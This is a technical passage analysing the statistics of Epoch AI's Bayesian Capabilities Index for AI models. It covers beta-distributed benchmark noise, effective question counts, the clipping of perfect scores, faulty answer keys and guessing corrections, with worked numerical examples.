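This changes how much each score influences the estimates. A residual's pull on a model's capability estimate is proportional to the residual times the slope of the curve, divided by the variance of the score. Under least squares, the variance is the same everywhere, so a four-point residual pulls only 8% as hard at an expected score of 98% as at 50%, where the curve is much steeper. Under the binomial shape, the variance shrinks in proportion to the slope, so the two cancel and the pull is roughly α/(4σ²) times the residual at any expected score. Scores near the ends of the curve therefore matter more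 than they used to, and so do scores on less noisy benchmarks, because halving σ quadruples the pull.

The mean and standard deviation don't determine how probable each possible score is. For that, Epoch AI uses a beta distribution:

score ~ Beta(μκ, (1 − μ)κ), where κ = (1 − 4σ²)/(4σ²).

The parameters have the same form as in the beta-binomial model, so the mean is μ and the variance is μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1). Since κ + 1 = 1/(4σ²), the variance is 4σ²μ(1 − μ), and its square root is the standard deviation above.

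With σ = 0.1, κ is 24. At an expected score of 50%, the distribution is close to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. At 95%, the standard deviation is 4.4 points and the distribution is lopsided: the most likely score is 99%, and a long tail stretches towards lower scores. A bell curve with a constant error of 10 points would instead put 31% of scores above 100%. (The beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first clips all scores to between 0.001 and 0.999, a step that affects the results, as Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points out.)

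In the beta-binomial model, the beta distribution describes a hidden success rate, and the number of correct answers is then drawn from a binomial distribution with that rate. The index uses the beta distribution for the published score itself, so σ has to account for every source of error, including sampling.

### The effective number of questions

A score on N independent questions has a variance of μ(1 − μ)/N. The index uses 4σ²μ(1 − μ). These are equal when

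N = 1/(4σ²),

so any σ corresponds to an effective number of questions. A benchmark with σ = 0.1 is as noisy as a test of 25 independent questions, however many it really contains. With σ = 0.05 the number is 100, and with σ = 0.2 it is about 6.

The effective number also determines how precisely a score measures capability. Dividing the standard deviation by the steepness of the curve gives a capability error of

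2σ/(α√(μ(1 − μ))).

For σ = 0.1 and a slope of α = 0.1, this is 4 index points at an expected score of 50% and 6.7 at 90%. Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9 (after removing what guessing would earn), but then keeps all the model's scores, including those near 0 and 1. With four benchmarks that have these values of σ and α and independent errors, a model's capability would have a standard error of 2 points if every score were 50% and 3.3 if every score were 90%, ignoring uncertainty about the curves themselves.

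If the effective number is much smaller than the actual number, most of the noise can't come from sampling. The ratio of the two is the share of the variance that the binomial formula accounts for. The table shows this share for benchmarks of different sizes if σ were 0.1 on all of them:

| Benchmark | Questions | σ from the binomial formula | Share of the variance if σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.091 | 83% |
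| Terminal-Bench | 89 | 0.053 | 28% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.036 | 13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 0.022 | 5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.005 | 0.2% |

A σ of about 0.1 is realistic. The earlier least-squares fit had a typical error of about 7 points on the scores it was fitted to and 9.9 points on scores left out of the fit. If expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, μ(1 − μ) averages 1/6, and these errors correspond to σ values of 0.09 and 0.12.

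### How benchmarks share information about their noise

Many benchmarks have too few scores to estimate σ reliably. Epoch AI therefore estimates all the noise scales together, assuming they come from a common distribution, which it also estimates from the data.

The common distribution is lognormal, so the logarithm of σ follows a bell curve, centred on the logarithm of a typical noise scale, σ_median, with width τ. Epoch AI's starting assumptions, or priors, for these two numbers are loose. The prior for σ_median is centred on 0.1, with 95% of its probability between about 0.04 and 0.27, and the prior for τ is centred on 0.5. At those central values, about two thirds of benchmarks have a σ between 0.06 (68 effective questions) and 0.17 (9 effective questions).

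Epoch AI cuts the distribution off at 0.5 because the parameters of the beta distribution would otherwise become zero or negative. This excludes no possible values, since a score with a mean of 50% can't have a standard deviation above 0.5.

The shared distribution pulls unusual estimates towards the typical value, and the pull is stronger for benchmarks with few scores. An approximation shows how much. With n residuals, the estimate of ln σ has a standard error of about 1/√(2n), so its variance is 1/(2n), while ln σ varies between benchmarks with a variance of τ². The weight on a benchmark's own data is then

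τ²/(τ² + 1/(2n)).

With τ = 0.5, a benchmark's own estimate gets 67% of the weight if it has four scores, 83% if it has ten and 96% if it has fifty. If the 3.8-point noise level that Ihle and Bynke used for FrontierMath Tier 4 came from ten residuals, and the typical σ is 0.1 (10 points), averaging the logarithms with weights of 83% and 17% gives a σ of about 4.5 points. Sharing information would partly correct an estimate that is too low by chance. It wouldn't remove the bias from pooling residuals near zero with larger ones from the middle of the curve, which the binomial shape is supposed to handle.

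### Fitting the index

The fit estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so without constraints, many solutions would fit equally well. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all expected scores unchanged. So does doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes. Epoch AI rules this out by requiring the difficulties to sum to zero and the slopes to have a geometric mean of 1. It then converts the results to the usual scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an index of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

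By construction, these two anchor models have no uncertainty in their scores. Errors in the distance between them still affect the scores of all other models, especially those far outside the range from 130 to 150. If the distance between the anchors on the original scale is uncertain by 3%, the score of a model 24 points above GPT-5 is uncertain by about 0.7 points for this reason alone. But this error moves all the leading models in the same direction, so it hardly affects comparisons between them.

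The Bayesian model gives a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of one best value. A sampling algorithm runs four separate chains, and each chain draws 1,000 sets of values for all the parameters, with more plausible sets drawn more often. An AI model's published index is the average of its 4,000 values, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those values.

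Capability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated, which slows sampling, so a standard setup needs about 12,000 draws per chain. Epoch AI shortens the run by first estimating the correlations in a pilot, which doesn't change the results. It also requires the chains to agree closely and every parameter to have at least 400 effectively independent draws. At that minimum, a stated probability of 72% would have a simulation error of about 2 percentage points.

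The prior on capability is flat and does not include a model's release date, developer or training compute. A new model's index therefore depends entirely on its benchmark scores, even if the model comes from a leading company.

### What changed in the results

Bogaart and colleagues give two reasons for the new method. It provides better-justified ranges for each model's index, and it can be used to calculate the probability that one model is more capable than another. For example, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

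The probability that one model is better than another is the share of draws in which it has the higher capability. If the difference between the two follows a bell curve, 72% means the estimated gap is about 0.6 times its standard deviation, and 99% means about 2.3 times. Comparing the models within each draw also accounts for errors they share. If a benchmark's difficulty is too high in one draw, the capability estimates of all the models tested on it are pushed up too, and most of this error cancels in the difference. Two models can therefore have overlapping 90% intervals even though one is very probably better.

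The index values themselves changed little, moving by about 1 point on average among models stronger than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in early 2023. That is small compared with the earlier error bars. In September 2026, *The ECI frontier has advanced by 14 points per year* (Barry, 2026) listed 90% intervals 2.8 points wide for OpenAI's o1 and 5.1 points wide for o1-mini.

Some leading models' scores changed more between publications. Lee put Astra at 166 in September, and by 11 November Epoch AI had it at 169. Epoch AI also adds new benchmark results from time to time, so the change of method may account for only part of the difference.

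The small average change is reassuring about the index but is weak evidence for the binomial shape, because most models have scores on several benchmarks and least squares already gave the most influence to scores in the middle of the curve, where the two error shapes are similar. The shape matters much more for the intervals and for models whose scores are mostly near the ends of the curve.

Barry developed a Bayesian version of the index before Epoch AI adopted one. He was an independent statistical consultant until May 2026, when he joined Epoch AI to manage the index, as he explained in *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*. Around the start of September, *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, presented an independent rebuild based on Barry's version, with the same main features of beta-distributed noise and a separate noise level for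 each benchmark.

### Whether the error really has a binomial shape

The binomial shape is well justified for sampling noise, even if questions come in groups or attempts share a success rate. But if σ is near 0.1 on a benchmark with hundreds of questions, sampling accounts for only a small part of the variance. The justification doesn't cover the other sources of error, so the shape depends on what they are.

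Models' particular strengths probably account for a large part of the error. In Lee's figures for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, a model's index in a single subject differs from its overall index by 2 to 4 points. The four-axis rebuild also supports this, since its version with several skills predicted left-out scores far better than the one with a single ability.

Suppose a strength acts as a shift in capability, so that a model performs on one benchmark as if its index were δ points higher. For small shifts, the expected score rises by αμ(1 − μ)δ. If δ has a standard deviation of τ_δ across models, the scatter in scores is

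ατ_δ × μ(1 − μ).

This error is proportional to μ(1 − μ), not to its square root, so it shrinks faster than a binomial-shaped error as μ approaches 0 or 1. We call it a shift-shaped error. With a slope of 0.2, a 3-point advantage in software engineering raises an expected score of 50% to 65%, but one of 95% only to 97%.

At an expected score of 50%, the scatter is ατ_δ/4, which is the noise scale σ. A σ of 0.1 therefore requires particular strengths with a standard deviation of 4 index points if the slope α is 0.1, or 2 points if it is 0.2. The differences in Lee's figures are of this size, so particular strengths could produce most of a σ of 0.1 without any sampling noise.

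The three shapes have very different consequences for capability estimates. The steepness of the curve is proportional to μ(1 − μ), so a shift-shaped error translates into the same capability error everywhere. The table shows how many times larger the capability error is than at an expected score of 50%:

| Expected score | Constant | Binomial-shaped | Shift-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
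| 80% | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 95% | 5.3 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 98% | 12.8 | 3.6 | 1 |

With a shift-shaped error, Ihle and Bynke's reading of FrontierMath Tier 4 would be precise to ± 0.75 index points at a score of 95%, the same as at 50%. At 95%, the margin would be ± 1.7 with a binomial-shaped error and ± 4 with a constant error.

Real residuals contain both sampling noise and strengths, whose variances add. Take a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and strengths with a standard deviation of 3 index points, and use the binomial formula for the sampling part. The capability errors, in index points, are then:

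| Questions | Error at 50% | Error at 95% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 4.2 | 7.3 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 12,032 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The error is fairly close to the binomial shape on a short test and has almost exactly the shift shape on a long one. An analyst who fitted a binomial-shaped error to mid-range scores on the 500-question test would expect a capability error of 7.2 points at a score of 95%, twice the true value. Using one shape for every benchmark is therefore a compromise, even if each benchmark has its own σ.

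Differences in setup complicate this further. A better scaffold may act much like a shift in capability, but technical failures lower scores proportionally. If a share f of attempts crashes regardless of the task, the expected score falls from μ to (1 − f)μ, and the loss, fμ, is largest for the best models. Anthropic's tests on Terminal-Bench had failure rates between 0.5% and 5.8%, depending on the computing resources. Going from the lowest rate to the highest reduces the score by 2.7 percentage points if the expected score without failures is 50%, and by 5.0 if it is 95%. If testers' failure rates vary this much, the error near 100% can be larger than the binomial shape allows.

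The choice of which results to include has an effect too. According to *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, Epoch AI uses each model's best score on each benchmark, while the rebuild treats every reasoning-effort setting as a separate model. The best of four equally good runs is on average 1.03 standard deviations too high, and its scatter is only 70% of a single run's. If reruns have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, a model tested four times gains about 1.5 points over one tested once. When this happens on most of its benchmarks, the fit treats it as higher capability, and the residuals don't reveal it. With a slope of 0.1, the gain is worth about 0.6 index points in the middle of the curve. (Higher effort can also make a model truly better, in which case the best score reflects a real difference between settings.)

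The intervals also rely on the beta likelihood's assumption that a model's errors on different benchmarks are independent. Sampling errors are independent, but a strength in mathematics raises a model's scores on all mathematics benchmarks together. If such strengths have a standard deviation of 3 index points, the average over four mathematics benchmarks still has an error of 3 points, whereas four independent errors of that size would average out to 1.5. So if a model's scores are mainly in one subject, its 90% interval is probably too narrow for its general capability, whichever error shape is right.

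### Estimating σ from residuals

An analyst can estimate the scale of a binomial-shaped error without a full Bayesian model. The ordinary estimate is the square root of the mean squared residual. To allow for the binomial shape, the analyst divides each squared residual by 4μ(1 − μ) before averaging. If the shape is right, every term then has an expected value of σ², whatever the value of μ.

Here is an invented example with five scores:

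| Expected score | Residual | Squared residual | 4μ(1 − μ) | Squared residual divided by 4μ(1 − μ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.0009 | 0.36 | 0.0025 |
| 0.30 | −0.06 | 0.0036 | 0.84 | 0.0043 |
| 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.0049 | 1.00 | 0.0049 |
| 0.80 | −0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.64 | 0.0025 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.19 | 0.0005 |
| Mean | | 0.00222 | 0.606 | 0.00294 |

Pooling gives σ = √0.00222 = 0.047, or 113 effective questions. Dividing first, which gives the binomial-shaped estimate, yields σ = √0.00294 = 0.054, or 85 effective questions. At an expected score of 50%, the two errors are similar, at 4.7 and 5.4 percentage points. At 95%, the pooled error is still 4.7 points, while the binomial-shaped error falls to 2.4.

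With only five residuals, each estimate has a relative error of about 32%, which is larger than the difference between them. More scores would reduce this random error, but if the binomial shape is right and the new scores have the same mix of expected values, the pooled estimate would still converge to √0.606 ≈ 78% of the true σ.

One large residual can dominate the standardised estimate when the score is near 0% or 100%, because the estimate divides residuals there by small numbers. If the last model had scored 91% instead of 96%, its residual would be −0.04, and the standardised estimate would rise from 0.054 to 0.067. The pooled estimate would rise only from 0.047 to 0.050.

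Both calculations treat the expected scores as known, so they ignore the fact that fitting the curve to the same data shrinks the residuals. If the five scores had also determined the benchmark's difficulty and slope, a standard correction would divide the sum of the standardised squares by 3 instead of 5, and σ would be 0.070. This correction matters more here than the choice between the two estimators. The Bayesian model accounts for the shrinkage automatically because it considers all plausible curves together with all plausible values of σ.

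### How data could decide between the shapes

A plot of squared residuals against μ(1 − μ) would show the shape of the error. A constant error gives a flat line, a binomial-shaped error gives a straight line through the origin with a slope of 4σ², and a shift-shaped error gives a parabola through the origin. If sampling and strengths both contribute, the points follow a straight line near the origin and then bend upwards. Large squared residuals near the origin would suggest crashes or some other error that persists at the ends. Plotting scores near 0% and near 100% separately would show which end it comes from.

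Squared residuals vary widely, so the plot needs many scores. On logarithmic axes, the three shapes are straight lines with slopes of 0, 1 and 2. If residuals are normally distributed and expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the estimated slope has a standard error of about 2.6/√n. For a benchmark with 40 scores, that is 0.42, barely small enough to distinguish a slope of 1 from a slope of 2. For the 1,324 scores in Ho and colleagues' original data, it would be 0.07 if the analyst gave each benchmark its own noise scale. The actual standard error would be somewhat larger because many scores are close to zero and the fitted curves are uncertain, but the combined data should be enough to distinguish the three shapes.

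The weaker models' scores on the main set of FrontierMath cluster so tightly near zero that a constant error already looks untenable for low scores. These results help less in choosing between the binomial and shift shapes, because sampling noise dominates at scores this low.

The shift shape also implies that steeper benchmarks should have a larger σ, because its noise scale is ατ_δ/4. If strengths varied equally on both benchmarks, ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) would have 2.6 times the σ of WeirdML (slope 0.08). Under pure binomial sampling, σ depends on the number of questions, not on the slope. Epoch AI's model estimates both α and σ for each benchmark, so an analyst could look for this relationship in its existing results.

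Predicting left-out scores is a more general test. The analyst removes some scores, fits each error model to the rest and adds up the log probability densities that each model assigns to the removed scores. UK AISI used a related measure, WAIC, to choose a beta-binomial model over a binomial one for GAIA. The method favours narrow predictions when they are right and penalises them heavily when they are wrong. In the five-score example, the pooled estimate gives a constant error of 4.7 points, while the binomial-shaped estimate gives 2.4 points at an expected score of 95%. If both errors follow bell curves, a new score there that is 1 point off has a density 1.9 times as high under the binomial-shaped error. A score that is 8 points too low has a density 36 times as high under the constant error. One miss of 8 points therefore offsets the binomial-shaped error's advantage from about six misses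 of 1 point.

The five invented scores are too few to show which error shape is right. With σ fitted separately for each shape, the scores are 2.6 times as probable under the binomial shape as under a constant error, and 1.6 times as probable under the shift shape as under the binomial. Ratios this small could easily arise by chance.

To check calibration, the analyst calculates the share of the predicted distribution that lies below each observed score. If the predictions are well calibrated, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the four-axis rebuild, too many were near the middle, so the predicted ranges were too wide. Assuming a binomial-shaped error would cause this at high and low scores if the true error were shift-shaped. The same pattern could arise because the fit had already used the scores it was predicting, especially as the average model had only about six scores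 for its four abilities. Repeating the check on left-out scores, separately for expected scores inside and outside the range of 20% to 80%, would help to tell these explanations apart.

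## Scores of exactly 100%: how the upper tail can distort a fit

The beta distribution that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses for its errors can't handle a perfect score. Near 100%, its density is proportional to (1 − x)^(b − 1), where x is the observed score, μ is the expected score, and b = (1 − μ)κ. At x = 1, the density is zero if b is above 1 and infinite if b is below 1. With a noise scale of σ = 0.05, κ is 99, so b equals 1 at an expected score of about 99%. The formula gives a perfect score zero density for a model with an expected score of 98% and infinite density for one at 99.5%.

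Epoch AI avoids this by clipping scores of 100% to 99.9% before the fit. As Tim H reported in November 2026, the index is sensitive to how Epoch AI clips these scores, even though a change of 0.1 percentage points is small compared with errors of several points.

Epoch AI uses each model's best result on each benchmark, which makes perfect scores more common in the data. On a 30-question test, a model with an expected score of 95% gets everything right in 21% of single runs, but the best of four runs is perfect 62% of the time.

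### How the clip sets the weight of a perfect score

Take two possible expected scores for a model, μ₁ and μ₂. The difference between their log-likelihoods measures how strongly an observed score x favours the first over the second. A difference of 1 means that the score is about 2.7 times as probable under μ₁. For the beta distribution, the difference is

κ(μ₁ − μ₂) × ln(x/(1 − x)) + K,

where K depends on κ and the two expected scores but not on x. The logarithm grows without limit as x approaches 1. It is 6.9 at 0.999 and 9.2 at 0.9999, and every further nine adds another 2.3.

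With μ₁ = 0.999, μ₂ = 0.98 and σ = 0.05, the multiplier κ(μ₁ − μ₂) is 1.88 and K is −10.9. If a perfect score is clipped to 0.999, it favours the higher expected score by 2.1 log-likelihood units, a factor of about 8. If it is clipped to 0.9999 instead, the difference grows to 6.4 units, a factor of more than 600, even though the model's answers are the same.

A binomial count gives much weaker evidence. For 30 right answers out of 30, the log-likelihood difference between expected scores of 99.9% and 98% is 30 × ln(0.999/0.98), or 0.6. This is reasonable, because a model with an expected score of 98% gets all 30 right 55% of the time.

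The comparison is slightly unfair to the beta distribution, because σ = 0.05 corresponds to 100 effective questions, not 30. A count of 100 out of 100 favours the higher expected score by 1.9 units, close to the 2.1 from clipping at 0.999. But this agreement depends on σ. With σ = 0.091, the binomial value for 30 questions, a perfect score clipped at 0.999 favours 98% over 99.9% by 1.1 units, so it counts as evidence against the stronger model. This happens because, at an expected score of 99.9%, this beta distribution puts nearly all its probability above 0.999, so its density at 0.999 itself is low. Matching the binomial evidence for this pair of expected scores would require clipping at 0.9989 for σ = 0.05 and at 0.99995 for σ = 0.091, so no single clipping value can suit benchmarks with different noise scales.

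### The effect on a capability estimate

A model's other scores limit the damage. Suppose they put its capability at the point where its expected score on one further benchmark is 98%, with a standard error of 2 index points. The further benchmark has a slope of 0.2 and a σ of 0.05, and the model gets everything right. The table shows how far this result raises the model's most probable capability:

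| Treatment of the perfect score | Rise in index points |
|---|---|
| Beta, clipped at 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Beta, clipped at 0.999 | 2.2 |
| Beta, clipped at 0.9999 | 3.3 |
| Beta, clipped at 0.99999 | 4.2 |
| Binomial count, 30 out of 30 | 0.4 |
| Binomial count, 100 out of 100 | 1.3 |

Moving the clip from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 1.1 points, about as much as the average change that Bogaart and colleagues reported when Epoch AI replaced the whole method. Even a score clipped to 0.999 affects the fit more than 100 right answers out of 100 would. Comparing only expected scores of 98% and 99.9% doesn't show this, because a score of 0.999 fits an expected score of 99.6% better than it fits either of those.

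The estimate for a model with many scores in the middle of the range would move less than the estimate for this one. The distortion is greatest for models that have saturated most of their benchmarks, which are usually the leading models.

The same choice arises for human scores in *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent rebuild of the index. The average human's score on VPCT, a visual puzzle test, comes from three volunteers and enters the fit as 0.999, as does a human panel's score on ARC-AGI-2. The rebuild requires a committee to be at least as able as its members on every skill, so a very high ability estimate for average humans from one puzzle test also sets a minimum for committees of average humans.

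### The effect on the noise scale

Scores near 100% can also distort the estimate of σ, which affects every model that took the benchmark. The earlier example with five invented scores gave a σ of 0.054 after standardising each squared residual and 0.047 from simple pooling. We can add a sixth model with an expected score of 99.5% and an observed score of 97%.

The residual is −0.025, smaller in magnitude than four of the other five. But 4μ(1 − μ) is 0.0199 at this expected score, so the standardised square is 0.000625/0.0199 = 0.0314, more than twice the sum of the other five. The standardised estimate of σ therefore rises from 0.054 to 0.088, and the effective number of questions falls from 85 to 33. The pooled estimate falls slightly, from 0.047 to 0.044.

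A point like this distorts Epoch AI's fit less than the standardised estimate, because the fit uses the whole beta distribution, including its long tail towards lower scores, and not only the variance. With σ = 0.054 and an expected score of 99.5%, the beta distribution gives a score of 97% or less about 2% of the time, compared with 0.05% for a bell curve with the same standard deviation. If the expected scores stay fixed, the σ that makes the observed scores most probable under the beta distribution is 0.053 for the original five scores and 0.059 when the sixth is included.

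A perfect score has the opposite pattern. Suppose the sixth model instead has an expected score of 98% and an observed score of 100%:

| Sixth score | Pooled σ | Standardised σ | σ from the beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.047 | 0.054 | 0.053 |
| 97%, expected 99.5% | 0.044 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| 100%, expected 98%, clipped at 0.999 | 0.044 | 0.057 | 0.074 |
| 100%, expected 98%, clipped at 0.9999 | 0.044 | 0.057 | 0.093 |

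The perfect score, which is only two percentage points above expectation, barely changes the first two estimates. It changes the beta distribution's estimate much more, by an amount that depends on the clipping value. A score's influence on a capability estimate is roughly proportional to 1/σ², so raising σ from 0.053 to 0.074 halves the influence of every other score on the benchmark, and raising it to 0.093 cuts that influence to a third.

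These figures overstate the effect in the full index. There, the model's capability estimate can rise to account for part of the unexpectedly high score, and the benchmarks' shared distribution of noise scales pulls an unusual σ towards the typical value. The changes in the capability estimate and in σ would still come partly from an arbitrary constant.

### Ceilings from faulty questions

Bad luck can lower a strong model's score from 99.5% to 97%, but errors in the answer key can cause the same drop every time the model is tested. If a share e of the questions is faulty and no model can earn credit for them, the highest possible score is 1 − e, and a model that would otherwise score μ is expected to score (1 − e)μ. With e = 2.5%, 99.5% becomes 97.0%, which matches the sixth score in the example.

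The distortion gets worse as models improve. The residual is −eμ, so its standardised square is

e²μ/(4(1 − μ)),

which grows without limit as μ approaches 1. With e still at 2.5%, it is 0.031 at an expected score of 99.5% and 0.156 at 99.9%. A flaw that nobody would notice in a benchmark's early years can eventually dominate the standardised estimate of its noise.

The fit can also distort the curve. If models of quite different capability all stop at 97.5%, a curve with a lower slope or higher difficulty will match their scores better than the true one. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* suggests giving each benchmark a ceiling so that saturation doesn't show up as extreme difficulty in the fit.

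FrontierMath shows how hard it is to know the ceiling in advance. Epoch AI had expert mathematicians review every problem, and second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be conservative. The June 2026 update then addressed errors in 42% of problems.

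These estimates imply very different capabilities. If a model has a raw score of 50% on the main set and the slope is 0.2, an error rate of 5% means that it solved 53% of the sound problems, which puts it 0.5 index points above the benchmark's difficulty. With an error rate of 10%, it solved 56% and is 1.1 points above. With the 43% that Epoch AI now gives for the old main set, it solved 88% and is 9.8 points above.

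Epoch AI's rescaling corrects for the old version's errors. It matters mainly for models that Epoch AI never retested, because a score on the new version replaces the old one in the fit.

The correction is probably too large, though. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that AI models had between them solved 57% of the problems. If 42% were faulty and could earn no credit, models would already have solved almost every sound problem, yet the same article judged another 20% likely to be out of reach. Models must have been able to get credit for some of the faulty problems, perhaps because the problem statement was ambiguous but the expected answer was still right. If only 30% of the main set's problems could earn no credit, a raw score of 50% would correspond to 71% of the solvable ones, not 88%, and the model would be 4.6 points above the benchmark's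 difficulty instead of 9.8.

Rescaling can also create new perfect scores. Tier 4 had 48 private problems, and an error rate of 40% means about 19 were faulty. A model that solved all 29 others would have a raw score of 60.4%. Dividing by 0.60 gives 100.7%, which is then clipped to 99.9%. A model that solved 28 would have a rescaled score of 97.2%, so solving the last problem moves it from an ordinary high score to one whose influence on the fit depends on the clip.

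Faulty problems also lower the scores of models that could have solved them the most. When Epoch AI regraded the Tier 4 problem affected by its grader's fault, the models with correct answers were GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. For the problem with the faulty statement, Epoch AI retested only the models that had scored above 10%. That saves money and probably reduces accuracy very little, since weaker models would rarely solve a Tier 4 problem even if it were stated correctly.

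### Alternatives to clipping

Several other treatments avoid an arbitrary clip. The table compares how strongly each one favours an expected score of 99.9% over 98% after a perfect result on 30 questions. The rows that use a beta distribution have κ = 99, as before:

| Treatment of the perfect score | Log-likelihood difference |
|---|---|
| Beta, clipped at 0.9999 | 6.4 |
| Beta, "at least 99.9%" | 5.2 |
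| Beta, clipped at 0.999 | 2.1 |
| Beta, "at least 98.3%" | 0.7 |
| Binomial count | 0.6 |
| Beta-binomial count | 0.5 |
| Left out | 0 |

With binomial counts, the probability of a perfect result is μᴺ, where μ is the expected score and N is the number of questions, and this is finite for any μ. This model requires the number of questions and right-or-wrong marks, which not every benchmark provides. METR Time Horizons, one of the 59 benchmarks in the index, measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, so it has no count of right answers. Rescaled scores aren't counts either, so the analyst would have to build guessing and ceilings into the capability curve rather than adjust the scores for them beforehand.

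A plain binomial model also ignores every source of error except sampling. In the same comparison, it would count 500 right answers out of 500 as 9.6 units of evidence, even if much of the benchmark's noise comes from models' particular strengths. The beta-binomial model allows for this extra variation and, with κ = 99, reduces the 9.6 units to 3.4. It needs no clipping, and it is the best of these options for benchmarks whose answers are marked right or wrong.

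Another approach keeps the beta distribution but treats a perfect score as "at least this high", which statisticians call censoring. The fit then uses the total probability above a threshold instead of the density at one point. The threshold has to depend on the number of questions. On a 30-question test, the next score below 100% is 96.7%, so a natural threshold is the midpoint between them, 98.3%. This gives 0.7 units of evidence, close to the binomial figure. On a 100-question test, the midpoint is 99.5% and the evidence is 2.3 units, compared with 1.9 from the binomial count.

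Using Epoch AI's current clip as the threshold would make the problem worse. With σ = 0.05, a model with an expected score of 99.9% scores above 0.999 83% of the time, while a model with an expected score of 98% does so only 0.5% of the time. This gives 5.2 units of evidence, more than twice as much as with the ordinary clipped score. Censoring removes the arbitrary constant only if the threshold comes from the benchmark itself.

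A third possibility is to give perfect scores a probability of their own and use the beta distribution only for the rest. It is hard to decide how that probability should depend on capability. If it is the same for all models, a perfect score provides no evidence about capability, which is plainly wrong. If the analyst sets it to μᴺ, a perfect score counts exactly as it does in the binomial model. Estimating the relationship separately for each benchmark takes at least one more parameter, and a benchmark with two or three perfect scores has too little data to estimate it.

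None of these methods corrects for a faulty answer key. Correcting for one requires adding a ceiling u to the capability curve, so that the expected score becomes u/(1 + exp(−α(C − D))). An audit can supply u, as it did for FrontierMath, but audits of difficult questions are expensive and can miss errors. Estimating u from the scores avoids this expense but works only once several models have reached the ceiling. At low scores, a curve with a ceiling of u looks the same as one without a ceiling whose difficulty is ln(1/u)/α points higher, so we can't tell from low scores alone which curve is right. With u = 0.6 and α = 0.2, the two difficulties differ by only 2.6 index points.

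An estimated ceiling can also be too low when hard questions are mistaken for faulty ones. All 150 of Wang's models failed the same 20% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, which would suggest a ceiling of 80% whether those tasks were broken or merely too hard for these models. If a later model solves some of them and scores 90%, a fit with the ceiling fixed at 80% has to treat the excess as noise, because it can't give even the most capable model an expected score above 80%. A range of plausible ceilings, informed by an audit of even a small sample of questions, is safer than a single estimate.

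Leaving out the tail scores is the simplest remedy, but it discards information. A model with an expected score of 80% gets 30 out of 30 only about once in 800 attempts, so a perfect result rules out weak models. The selection can also introduce a bias. Suppose an analyst drops all scores above 90%, and a model has an expected score of 92% on a benchmark with σ = 0.05. Its score falls below 90% in about 22% of cases, and those scores average 88.1%. The analyst would keep this model's score only when it was below expectation, and with a slope of 0.2, the capability estimate from that score would be about 2 index points too low on average. Selecting scores by their expected value from a preliminary fit, instead of by their observed value, avoids most of this bias.

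If changing the likelihood is too much work, an analyst can at least repeat the fit with scores clipped at 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 and publish the estimates side by side. An estimate that barely changes has enough support from scores in the middle of the scale. If a model's estimate changes by more than the width of its error bar, the published interval is too narrow because it omits the uncertainty from the choice of clip.

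## GPQA Diamond and the effect of guessing

On multiple-choice tests, guessing also makes the error hard to model near the bottom of the scale. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions with four options each, so a model that guesses every answer gets about 50 right. Its score is about 25%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Analysts usually subtract the score expected from guessing, which puts the guesser at about zero. This is reasonable for the score, but a binomial-shaped error calculated from the adjusted score also falls to zero, even though the guesser's score still varies as much as before.

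### Two ways to account for chance

The first way is to rescale the score before fitting anything. A raw score s becomes (s − c)/(1 − c), where c is the chance level, so 25% on GPQA becomes 0 and 100% stays 100%. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, which documents the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models, gives an example in which a raw GPQA score of 60% becomes 46.67%. The leaderboard sets any score below 25% to 0. If a benchmark's parts have different numbers of options, it rescales each part separately and then averages the results. Raw scores of 70%, 40% and 60% on parts with two, five and three options become 40%, 25% and 40%, which average 35%. Epoch AI also rescales scores so that random guessing scores zero before it fits the Epoch Capabilities Index.

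The second way keeps the raw score and starts the capability curve at the chance level:

μ = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

On GPQA Diamond, this curve rises from a floor of 25% to 100%. A model whose capability C equals the difficulty D has an expected score of 62.5%, halfway between the floor and 100%. Test theorists call this the three-parameter model, because each question has a difficulty, a slope and a floor. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) traces it to Birnbaum's 1968 work and interprets it as describing a person who knows the answer with probability q and otherwise guesses, succeeding with probability c. The chance of a right answer is then q + (1 − q)c, which equals c + (1 − c)q. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied the same curve to whole benchmark scores, with the floor fixed at one divided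 by the number of options.

Both methods predict the same average scores, since rescaling the second curve gives the first. Ignoring chance is worse than using either method. Ho and colleagues noted that scores on four-option tests typically start at 25%, but their formula starts at zero. On a curve that starts at zero with a slope of 0.2, a raw score of 25% places a model 5.5 index points below the benchmark's difficulty. A model 30 points below would also score about 25% by guessing, so the curve would place it only about 5.5 points below.

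The two methods differ in how much noise they assume around those averages.

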